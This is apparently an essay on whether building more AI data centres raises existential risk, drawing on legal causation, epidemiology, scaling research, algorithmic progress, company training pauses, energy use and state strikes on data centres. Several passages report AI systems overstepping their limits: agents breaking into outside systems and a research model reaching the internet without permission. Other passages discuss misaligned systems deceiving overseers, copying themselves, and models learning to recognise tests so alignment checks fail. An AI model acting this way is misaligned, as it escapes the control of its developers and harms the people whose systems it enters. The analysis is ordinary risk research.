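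The comparison with oxygen also fits the buildout less well than it fits compute in general. Oxygen is background to a house fire because it is always there. If someone let air into a chamber that engineers had kept free of oxygen and a fire broke out, the air would be the obvious cause. Today's stock of chips might count as background, but the planned construction departs from existing conditions, and companies have chosen it deliberately. Even on Hart and Honoré's terms, the buildout starts out as a candidate cause and loses that status only if something later breaks the causal chain.

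### Foreseeable acts

Courts do not apply Hart and Honoré's rule consistently. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article in the Cambridge Law Journal, collects decisions that are hard to reconcile with it. If a suspect uses a hostage as a shield and a police officer's bullet kills the hostage, the suspect can be criminally responsible for the death. Yet the officer's shot may be voluntary and careless enough for a civil court to hold the police liable for negligence. The same problem arises when an assault victim dies after negligent medical treatment, because the attacker often remains a legal cause of the death.

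The article's preferred principle comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that another person's act is less likely to break the causal chain "the more expectable human behavior is, whether voluntary or not". Feinberg also considers how strong a stimulus the earlier actor supplied. If a slight stimulus was enough, the responder's character mostly explains the act, but if only an extreme one would have produced it, the act is partly attributable to whoever supplied the stimulus.

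In *Wallace*, an English case that the article discusses, a woman threw acid over a former partner, leaving him with constant pain and permanent disability. After doctors ruled out any improvement, he requested and received euthanasia in Belgium, where it was lawful. His decision and the doctors' were both informed and deliberate. The trial judge ruled that there was no murder case to answer, but the Court of Appeal disagreed and told the judge to ask the jury whether the man's suicide had been reasonably foreseeable at the time of the attack. The article argues that, on Feinberg's approach, the attacker plainly remained a cause of the death, since the man sought euthanasia only because she had ruined his life. The jury convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent, so the foreseeability test did not produce the result the article supports.

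Feinberg's principle has mixed implications for misuse. Misuse of powerful AI is expectable, since researchers and politicians have been predicting it for years. But a data centre supplies only the means for mass murder, to a person who already has the motive, which is a weak push in Feinberg's sense. In *Kennedy (No 2)*, another case the article discusses, the House of Lords held that a man who had supplied a drug did not cause the death of the user, who had freely chosen to inject it.

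Courts use these rules to decide who should go to prison or pay damages, usually after the harm has happened, rather than to measure risk. A water company that expects someone to try to poison its reservoir puts up a fence, even though the poisoner would bear the blame, because it counts the poisoner's free choice among the things that make an unfenced reservoir dangerous. The probability of catastrophe likewise includes every free choice people might make with AI, each weighted by how likely it is.

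### Fundamental causes

Epidemiologists have had a similar argument about poverty and disease. Some held that social conditions were only proxies for the true, more immediate causes, such as high cholesterol. *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease* (Link and Phelan, 1995) replied that tracing the intermediate steps shows how a social condition harms health, and so confirms that it is a cause. For example, public-health officials tell people to cook poultry thoroughly and wash their knives, but these precautions are necessary only because contaminated food reaches the shops. The paper attributes that partly to cuts in the number of government inspectors during the 1980s. On this account, the cuts and the undercooking are both causes of the resulting infections.

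Their stronger argument is that when someone blocks one intermediate step, others can take its place. In 1964 the sociologist Charles Kadushin noted that sanitation, immunisation and access to medical care had improved greatly for poorer Americans, and concluded that they were no longer more likely than others to develop disease. He was badly wrong, because although the old mechanisms had weakened, others replaced them, including smoking, diet and lack of exercise. Before the 1960s there was no evidence that poorer people smoked more. The gap opened as knowledge of the dangers spread and better-off people were more likely to quit.

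Link and Phelan call a social condition a *fundamental cause* of disease if it determines access to broadly useful resources, such as money, knowledge and power. People can use these resources to avoid whatever the main health risks are, so the condition affects many diseases through many mechanisms, and its effect persists if any one of them is blocked. The theory applies only where diseases, risks or treatments keep changing, because otherwise blocking the known mechanisms one by one would steadily reduce the effect.

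Compute resembles a fundamental cause in some ways, because it is a general resource, AI is changing quickly, and closing one route to harm leaves others open. A filter that stops a model from helping with dangerous biological viruses does not prevent cyberattacks, and a method that keeps today's models honest may fail on more capable ones. The buildout may therefore still add risk after developers have dealt with the failures they currently know about.

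The resemblance has limits. Link and Phelan had decades of health records to draw on, and nothing comparable exists for compute and catastrophe. In their theory, more of the resource protects the people who have it, whereas compute can help both attackers and defenders. Also, "misaligned or misused" covers many mechanisms, and if developers and governments could block all of them, the part of the risk that runs through such systems would disappear. Setting q to zero in the invented example assumes they have done so. That is a legitimate thought experiment for isolating the direct effect, but no one can set q to zero in practice, so the result is a poor guide to what more construction would do.

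### Whether a misaligned AI system is an intervening agent

When someone misuses an AI system, the intervening agent is a person, but it is less clear whether a misaligned system is itself an intervening agent. The system acts after the data centre opens, its behaviour matters to the harm, and the builder did not ask for that behaviour, so the system could satisfy some of the law's conditions for breaking a causal chain. The conditions about culpability and responsible agency are harder to meet. The law does not treat the act of a very young child, or of someone who is insane or very drunk, as breaking the chain, although all of them can act on purpose. Similarly, a system could plan a deception skilfully and still lack whatever makes an adult responsible for deceiving someone.

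California has legislated on a narrower version of this problem. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, allows defences when harm comes from an independent cause. Developers or users might therefore try to escape liability by pointing to their system's autonomy. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot plead that it caused the harm autonomously, but can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

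The section prevents certain defendants in civil cases from relying on the idea that AI systems are agents. This is a decision about who should pay, and the section does not declare the idea false. It also does not mention companies that only build data centres or rent out chips, so a court would have to decide whether such a company had "used" the AI system that a customer ran on its machines.

If a misaligned system is not a responsible agent, it could break the causal chain on Hart and Honoré's account only as an abnormal coincidence. That is implausible for a failure that prominent researchers have repeatedly warned about. In that case, the data centre remains a candidate cause of a catastrophe by misalignment but is mere background to one by misuse, even though a percentage point of risk is equally serious on either route. If later systems did qualify as responsible agents, the data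 centre would be background in both cases. The builder's causal standing would then fall as the systems became more autonomous, even though the danger might be growing. This result is tolerable when the aim is to assign blame, but the account would make no sense as a theory of risk.

### Hardware as an earlier cause and as part of the system

Compute is used to make and operate the hazard itself, so it is not an external stressor. A stressor acts from outside on something that already exists and usually does its damage by weakening it, as a heatwave does to someone with a weak heart. Great-power war fits this description fairly well when it undermines the cooperation that keeps other dangers in check.

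During training, chips adjust the model's numbers until it performs well, after which the model no longer needs those chips. The company could copy the numbers to another site and demolish the building where it trained the model, and the model would still exist. The compute used in training can therefore fairly be called an indirect cause of any harm the model does later, as a car factory is of accidents its cars have years later.

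Running a model differs from training it because the hardware is then part of the system that acts. The model's weights do nothing in storage. When a misaligned system deceives an overseer or copies itself, chips in a data centre are carrying out the calculations and sending the signals. The nearest comparison may be a nuclear weapon, where the centrifuges that enrich the uranium are an earlier cause of the bomb, but the uranium is inside it when it explodes. With AI, the same chips can fill both roles, by training a model and later running it.

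Philosophers disagree about whether a part can cause what the whole does. On Pearl's test, running chips are a cause of an AI system's behaviour, because cutting their power would stop it. *Mind Causality*, which is about minds and brains, argues that passing such a test is not enough, because cause and effect must also belong to the same level of explanation. On this view, one neuron's activity can cause another's, and a person's reason can cause an action, but the neurons do not cause the reason. Applied to AI, this would mean that one chip's activity can cause another's and a system's plan can cause its message, but the chips together make up the plan and do not cause it. This view is contested, but the choice matters little here, because the running chips are present where the harm begins on either view.

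Hardware is part of any misaligned AI system, which limits what the mediation formulas can do. To calculate a controlled direct effect, one must set the cause and the mediator separately. A misaligned system cannot run without hardware, so when the cause is compute as such, some of the combinations the formulas need are impossible. The formulas still work when the cause is the buildout, because a dangerous system could run on chips that already exist.

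Even where the formulas apply, they may not divide responsibility into shares that add up to the whole. Suppose that Pearl's patient takes aspirin only when treated with the drug, and recovers only with both. The drug's total effect is then a full recovery. But neither the drug nor the aspirin works alone, so the direct and indirect effects, each measured from the untreated state, are both zero. In the invented example, the two parts added up to the total because the formula adds one route to the other. A model and the chips that run it are more like the drug and the aspirin. Neither does anything alone, so it is pointless to ask what fraction of the harm came from each.

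A data centre is not a direct risk even when it is part of a dangerous system, because the same chips could run a harmless model. "Indirect" accurately describes how more construction changes the odds, since cancelling a planned site could change the chance that a dangerous system ever exists, or how widely it could spread. The word is misleading about the hardware's role when a system acts, because the system is running on those machines and cutting their power would stop that copy immediately.

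## How computing power raises risk through AI systems

A company can use extra compute to train a larger model, run more of the experiments that lead to better models, or run more copies of a finished model for longer. Training and experiments may make AI systems more capable, and running more copies may bring them into contact with more people and machines. Extra compute could lead to a catastrophe in these ways only if some of the systems were also misaligned or misused, which may not happen.

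### The links and what would break them

A language model's errors tend to fall fairly regularly as developers increase its size, training data and training compute. Adding chips would no longer lead to better models if larger training runs stopped yielding improvements, if developers ran out of useful data, or if they used their new chips for something else.

The link between bigger training runs and better models has sometimes been loose. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text they have not seen, which is a measure of *pretraining*, the long first stage of training. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that the score barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training and from "reasoning"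 models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those methods also use compute, but in different ways.

Pretraining then began to improve again, steeply in 2026. OpenAI, interpreting its own data, attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

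Experiments need compute because many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one. Anson Ho makes this point in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay for a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Extra compute would stop helping here if research had to wait for people instead of chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks, of which AI can do a share α and only humans can do the rest. Even with unlimited compute, a human staff of size L then has a research capacity of at most

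L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ, which is below one, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for missing work on another. If σ is 0.5, for instance, and AI can do half the tasks, the ceiling is four times the capacity of the staff alone. If AI can do nine tenths of them, the ceiling is 100 times. It rises without limit as the last human tasks disappear, so this break in the chain would not survive the full automation of research.

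The number of copies depends on compute most directly, because every copy needs chips to run on. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks using tools such as web browsers. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The agent figure is higher because it also reflects memory and the connections between chips, so a count of raw computing power can understate how many agents the hardware will support. Extra copies would add little danger if they were too unreliable to achieve more than a single copy could, or if nobody connected them to anything important. A legal limit on deployment could have the same effect.

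The last link would break if developers could reliably prevent both misalignment and misuse.

### How strongly capability depends on compute

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by *time horizon*, the length of software task that a system completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Compute also grew steadily over those years, but the correlation alone does not show that compute caused the increase. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) therefore combines a model of how compute might drive the increase with a separate test.

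In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C)

The product A × C is called *effective compute*, because better algorithms do the same work as more chips. Algorithms improve at a speed that depends on E, the compute that researchers spend on experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as algorithms improve, and λ measures how much running more experiments helps. When E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Compute therefore raises the time horizon both through training and through better algorithms, and halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of the time horizon. If compute stopped growing, algorithms would keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

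The test used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of compute. Across about four orders of magnitude of training compute, a single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within the groups compared, and 95 per cent after correcting for how efficiently the developers had divided compute between model size and data. The estimated slope of 0.454 means that ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

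This is good evidence that compute matters with algorithms held fixed, though it comes from only two model families. Whitfill and colleagues inferred one family's time horizons from other benchmarks, and the relationship levelled off somewhat among the largest models. The researchers call the results consistent with their theory but not decisive, and note that other theories would predict the same pattern.

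One estimate is that if compute grew as OpenAI had projected, with a slowdown from about 2028, systems that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay would be seven years. If capability gains from added compute are levelling off, the delays would be longer still, because each further gain would take more compute.

All these forecasts assume that compute, not research labour, limits progress in algorithms. This excludes a *software-only* acceleration, in which AI systems do the research and improve themselves on existing hardware. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50, but a vast number of AI researchers might change the result substantially.

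Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined whether labour can substitute for compute. They collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Researchers' pay rose relative to the price of computation, and the firms used more compute per employee. The size of that increase indicates the *elasticity of substitution*, or how readily one input replaces the other. If the elasticity is above one, extra researchers can make up for scarce compute fairly well, whereas at zero they achieve nothing without more compute.

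Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor in AI research, which measures how easily one can replace the other. They obtained 2.58 with a model that counts raw compute, and −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a model that counts experiments close in size to the largest current AI models. Raw compute became much cheaper, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive because AI models grew so quickly. If raw compute is what researchers need, automated researchers might make rapid progress on today's chips. If they need near-frontier experiments, a shortage of chips would hold back progress no matter how many automated researchers there were.

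The data are not enough to choose between the models. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every firm's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Whitfill and colleagues later assumed, in one of their checks, that training took only a tenth of the total, which would make research compute nine times training compute. The elasticity estimates depend more on whether the ratio stayed constant than on its level, but the gap between these assumptions suggests that outsiders know little about the ratio.

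More recent evidence somewhat favours labour. METR found that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). If compute were the only limit on research, AI assistance should have made little difference. But Anthropic was also buying far more compute during this period, so we cannot infer from the finding how quickly its models would have improved on a fixed stock of chips.

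### Efficiency gains and a freeze on hardware

Developers also learn to get the same capability from less compute, and a freeze on hardware would not directly stop this. If the amount they need falls to a third in a year, a fixed stock of chips can do at the end of the year what would have taken three times as many chips at the start.

Estimates of the yearly gain from algorithmic progress vary widely. Ho and several co-authors estimated about threefold in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by fitting a statistical model to data on past language models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about threefold, but from the price of running open models at a given level of performance, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Whitfill and colleagues infer 3.5-fold from the growth in time horizons that compute does not explain, with a confidence interval from about 2 to 37. Ho's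 best guess has since risen to tenfold, including the later stages of training, and he gives an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60× from a weighted average over several levels of capability. The median is 16×, and the paper forecasts about 20× for the coming year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 200×.

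To see what these figures imply for a freeze, suppose that training compute would otherwise have grown 4.1-fold a year, and that a freeze stops this growth at once but leaves efficiency gains untouched. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites the 4.1-fold figure as an estimate for notable models. Compute growth and efficiency gains multiply, so the last column compares their logarithms.

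| Yearly efficiency gain | Time for fixed hardware to become ten times as effective | Growth in effective compute that a freeze removes |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 25 months | 56% |
| 10× | 12 months | 38% |
| 60× | 7 months | 26% |

On these assumptions, a freeze would remove more than half of the growth if the low estimate is right, and about a quarter if the high one is. In every case, it would delay any given capability but not prevent it.

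However, the sixtyfold figure is probably the wrong one for the most advanced systems, because it measures *catch-up* progress, the rate at which developers can reproduce a capability someone has already achieved. They can do this cheaply through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of an earlier model's capabilities for about 3 per cent of the training compute, but the earlier model had to exist first. Catch-up progress matters greatly for misuse, because it determines how soon many people can afford a dangerous capability. It is a poor guide to how quickly a company could reach a new capability on old chips.

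A freeze on computing power would probably also limit efficiency gains, because some of those gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models and removed recent improvements one at a time, measuring how much extra compute each model then needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They also compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM design at a range of sizes. The Transformer's efficiency advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at one level of error to 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimated that the move from LSTMs to early Transformers produced a 352-fold efficiency gain.

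After adding the other changes, they find a total gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of it comes from two changes whose benefits depend on the amount of compute: the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and the quantity of training data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how this could mislead anyone measuring progress. As companies trained larger Transformers, the gap between them and the old design widened, which looked like a steady flow of new inventions. Without growing compute, the apparent progress would have been much smaller. Gundlach and colleagues therefore warn that regulatory limits on compute "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress".

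If they are right, the table understates what a freeze would do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses an extreme version of the idea in a formula for capability:

C = min(A, T) × T

In this formula, C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, because min(A, T) is still 10. Doubling T to 20 would then raise capability to 400. If capability followed this formula, much better algorithms would have no effect until more chips arrived, and would then take effect very quickly.

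There are good reasons not to draw so strong a conclusion. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the result for 2023 depends on what Ho calls "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had tested for the same dependence on scale in data from real models and found it negligible, although such data make it hard to separate the effects of better algorithms from those of bigger budgets. The experiments also leave out improvements in data and in the later stages of training. Ho thinks better data drove much of the recent progress, partly because capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

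*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also offers a rival explanation of the result. Growth in compute may have led researchers to develop algorithms that suit large amounts of it. If compute stopped growing, they would have reason to look for algorithms that work better on a fixed amount. Nobody knows how many such algorithms remain to be found, and researchers can't work it out from past data, because compute grew throughout the period the data cover.

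A freeze on construction would not hold training compute constant, because companies could devote a larger share of their existing chips to training. The largest runs could therefore keep growing for some time. Developers with small budgets would keep advancing too. According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), they catch up in the long run even if leading companies keep many of their discoveries secret, as long as some progress is shared across the field. A hardware freeze is therefore likely to delay dangerous capabilities by an uncertain amount, and the delay would be longest if algorithms depend on compute as strongly as Gundlach and colleagues suspect.

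### Added compute in safe and unsafe systems

In the hypothetical comparison of fast and slow construction, extra compute added far more risk when misalignment or misuse was more likely, a dependence statisticians call an *interaction*. It also arises when companies run more copies of an AI system without making it more capable.

Suppose each copy of a system has a small, independent chance of starting a catastrophe during a year, and a company doubles the number of copies from 1,000 to 2,000. These figures are also invented.

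| Chance per copy | Risk with 1,000 copies | Risk with 2,000 copies | Added risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 0.0001 |
| One in 10,000 | 9.5% | 18.1% | 8.6 |
| One in 100 | 99.996% | almost 100% | 0.004 |

If AI systems are very safe, going from 1,000 copies to 2,000 doubles the risk of catastrophe, but the risk remains negligible. If they are moderately unsafe, it adds 8.6 percentage points. If they are extremely unsafe, it again adds almost nothing, because 1,000 copies already make catastrophe nearly certain. Someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain with existing hardware therefore has less reason to worry about new data centres than someone who thinks it is only possible.

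Real copies of an AI system are not independent, because they share the same weights. A flaw in one is usually a flaw in all of them, and doubling the copies of a system that turns out to be harmless adds no risk. Copies might also work together. If harm required 1,500 of them to cooperate, going from 1,000 copies to 2,000 would make that harm possible.

Compute may also change how safe the systems are. Developers use it for alignment research and monitoring, which would make each copy less dangerous. But greater capability might make systems harder to control. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased models were both more capable and harder to control in internal tests, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (*Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas*, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects current methods of checking alignment to work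 less well as models get better at recognising tests. If capability and the chance of misalignment rise together, added compute increases risk more than either change would alone.

### OpenAI's pauses and what followed

Two pauses at OpenAI in 2026 show that a company can restrict the use of compute without giving up the hardware. In August, after its agents had broken into outside systems in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives higher scores for better results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, and that many other jobs would restart only once they met new security requirements. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI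 says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported.

The September pause was wider. After a research model reached the internet without permission, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with internal work in which they used tools. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running, the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it tightened security and barred internet access.

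OpenAI restricted the use of its AI systems, the mediator, without changing its computing power, the cause. It had the same chips before, during and after each pause, but their permitted uses changed within days. A critic of construction freezes can fairly cite this as evidence that controlling AI systems need not begin with limits on construction. A supporter can reply that restrictions on use can also be lifted within days, and that only the company's own judgement kept the September pause in place.

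The August changes also show why compute can reduce risk as well as raise it. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20 per cent as much compute as the activity being monitored. A company short of chips would have to choose between monitoring its systems and running more of them. Extra compute makes that choice easier, although the company may not use it for monitoring.

OpenAI later postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, and then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay, that Anthropic may extend it, and that smaller-scale research continues.

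Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it lets a new frontier model help build the next one. This affects the research link by briefly withholding the extra labour that the new model could supply. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has not shown similar restraint in buying hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and came to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic lifts its restrictions, it will have far more compute than when it imposed them.

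### From capability to catastrophe

Researchers have measured the relationship between compute and capability, though with wide margins of error. The relationship between capability and existential catastrophe is inferred rather than measured, because no such catastrophe has happened.

Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that the improvements that make a system more useful also give it dangerous abilities. A system that writes better code might write code to copy itself, and one that understands what people want might learn to manipulate them. One person with such help might do what used to take a team of experts. The argument is plausible because the abilities overlap, but it shows only that a more capable system *could* do more harm, not how likely it is to do so. Their chart of risk rising with capability is an illustration, and they say its curves are not a forecast.

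Even in the measured part of the chain, average performance is easier to predict than particular abilities. Pachocki reports that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared once the prediction error of OpenAI's models fell below 0.8 on the company's scale, which was not obvious beforehand. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.7, but does not know what they will be. A developer could therefore forecast quite accurately how a larger training run would affect the error and still be surprised by a dangerous ability. Test scores can also overstate what a system can do. When Epoch AI tried six models on its own work in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of employees, including the two that led its index of capabilities.

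In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, and by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Such incidents show that capable systems can act against their developers' intentions and affect computers the developers do not own, but not that a system would pursue a catastrophe or could cause one against determined resistance.

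The claim that the buildout raises existential risk therefore rests on two kinds of support. Experiments and historical data make it likely that more compute brings dangerous capabilities sooner, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The claim that those capabilities could lead to catastrophe depends on arguments about how systems and people will behave in conditions that have not yet arisen, and some critics reject it outright. Researchers could help test it by measuring how often systems exceed their authority as capability rises and safeguards stay the same. A rising rate would strengthen the claim, but much more evidence would be needed to show that unauthorised access could lead to the end of civilisation.

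## Harm that needs no misaligned or misused AI

The buildout could cause harm even if developers prevent both misalignment and misuse. Data centres burn fuel, and armies can bomb them. The systems they run might also weaken human control of society while doing exactly what their users ask. If any of these routes could lead to an existential catastrophe, then misaligned or misused systems are not the only way data centres can do existential harm. The routes differ in how much risk they pose and in whether they need another hazard, such as nuclear weapons, to cause a catastrophe.

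### Electricity, emissions and air pollution

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes the most widely used figures on data centres' energy use. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts their electricity consumption at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025. That was about 1.7 per cent of the 28,200 TWh the world used that year, a total given in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. The IEA's latest annual outlook, from November 2026, projects that data centres' consumption will double to 1,000 TWh by 2030, with AI sites accounting for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports both figures). That would be about 3 per cent of the world's electricity.

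In April 2025 the IEA estimated that generating electricity for data centres released 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, out of global emissions of 41.6 billion tonnes, according to TRT World's *AI-driven data centres to double power use by 2030, IEA says*. The new outlook forecasts a 70 per cent rise in data centres' emissions by 2030. If the starting point is still near 180 million tonnes, the total in 2030 would be about 300 million, or 0.7 per cent of today's global emissions. In 2025 the agency expected 300 million tonnes in 2035, and a year later it raised that forecast to 350 million. By 2030, according to Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*, gas will supply about 60 per cent of the electricity for AI data centres in the United States, and coal will supply about half in China.

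These quantities are very far from an existential outcome. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. If data centres emitted 350 million tonnes every year until 2100, they would add about 0.01°C. The IEA scenarios in Down To Earth's *COP31* project about 2.5°C or 2.9°C of warming from all sources by then, depending on which policies governments carry out.

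In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord mentions a much more extreme case, in which humanity burns all known fossil fuel reserves and releases 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon. Models suggest this would cause 9 to 13 degrees of warming, and he still knows of no mechanism by which that would end civilisation. Data centres emitting 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would take more than 50,000 years to release that much carbon.

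Another crude comparison starts from Ord's estimate that the direct risk from climate change is one in a thousand. If data centres' part of that risk matched their 0.8 per cent share of emissions in 2035, it would be about one in 120,000. The relationship is probably not proportional, since the last tenth of a degree could do more damage than the first, and Ord thinks climate change may add up to ten times as much risk indirectly. But even after a large correction the risk would be small, and data centres that already exist would account for part of it.

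The use of AI may affect the climate more than the data centres themselves do. The IEA estimates that economic growth driven by AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035. If emissions rose in proportion, the increase would be one to five times the emissions from data centres. The IEA also estimates that known uses of AI could save energy equal to 3 per cent of the world's final consumption if industry overcame the obstacles to adopting them. It is therefore unclear whether the use of AI would raise or lower emissions overall.

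Air pollution is a more immediate danger to people living near data centres and their power stations. Some developers in the United States are building their own gas-fired generators because connecting to the grid is slow. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of these generators to power data centres by 2030, mostly in that country. Han, Wu and colleagues estimated in *The Unpaid Toll* (2024) that pollution linked to American data centres could cause about 1,300 premature deaths a year by 2030. The World Health Organization attributes more than four million deaths a year worldwide to outdoor air pollution. A toll of 1,300 deaths a year deserves regulation, but humanity has survived centuries of far worse air pollution without coming close to extinction.

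AI sites could also destabilise electricity grids, because their demand can swing by more than half of capacity within a second. The likely result is a blackout, and grid operators usually restore power within days.

These burdens can all arise without a misaligned or misused system, so they would be exceptions to the "only" claim if they could be existential, but they could not be under any published projection.

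### Military strikes on data centres

On 1 March 2026, during the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates, as RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* recounts. Amazon confirmed the hits and said that a nearby strike had damaged a third site in Bahrain, according to AFP's *Drones hit Amazon data centers, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war* (2026). The attack took two of the three clusters of data centres in Amazon's Emirati region offline. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that the outages affected banking and payments. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called it the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS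 data centers*.

The evidence for later strikes is weaker. Bahrain's interior ministry blamed Iranian aggression for a fire at the premises of a company it did not name, and Amazon declined to comment, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed the core of Amazon's data centre in Bahrain in retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power station under construction. Amazon did not confirm the claim on its public status page (w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026)).

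Republic World's *Amazon Bahrain Data Centres Damaged Following Recent Iranian Military Strikes* reports that the Guards said they were aiming at data centres that supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. It also cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude for analysis and operational support. The strikes show that a state at war will treat commercial data centres as targets. They are poor evidence that data centres start wars, because the war was already under way. The damage was also of a kind that companies can repair.

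The definition of misuse, taken literally, would include ordinary warfare, because an officer who uses an AI system to choose targets intends serious harm to the enemy. But people who warn of misuse usually mean criminals, terrorists or a group seizing power. Counting every military use as misuse would preserve part of the "only" claim, but it would use the term more broadly than they do.

### Sabotage between rival states

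A more dangerous possibility is that one great power attacks another's data centres to stop it from building superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, explains why a state might do this. A state that builds superintelligence may gain overwhelming military power if it keeps control of the system, and everyone may die if it doesn't. When one state is close to succeeding, a rival that waits could lose everything either way, so it has a reason to wreck the project first.

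A state that feared a rival's AI project would have many ways to sabotage it. Spies could tamper with a training run, hackers could attack the power supply or cooling, and missiles could destroy the chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that because large AI projects are so vulnerable, the great powers already deter one another from a sudden bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They recommend measures to keep it stable, such as building large data centres far from cities.

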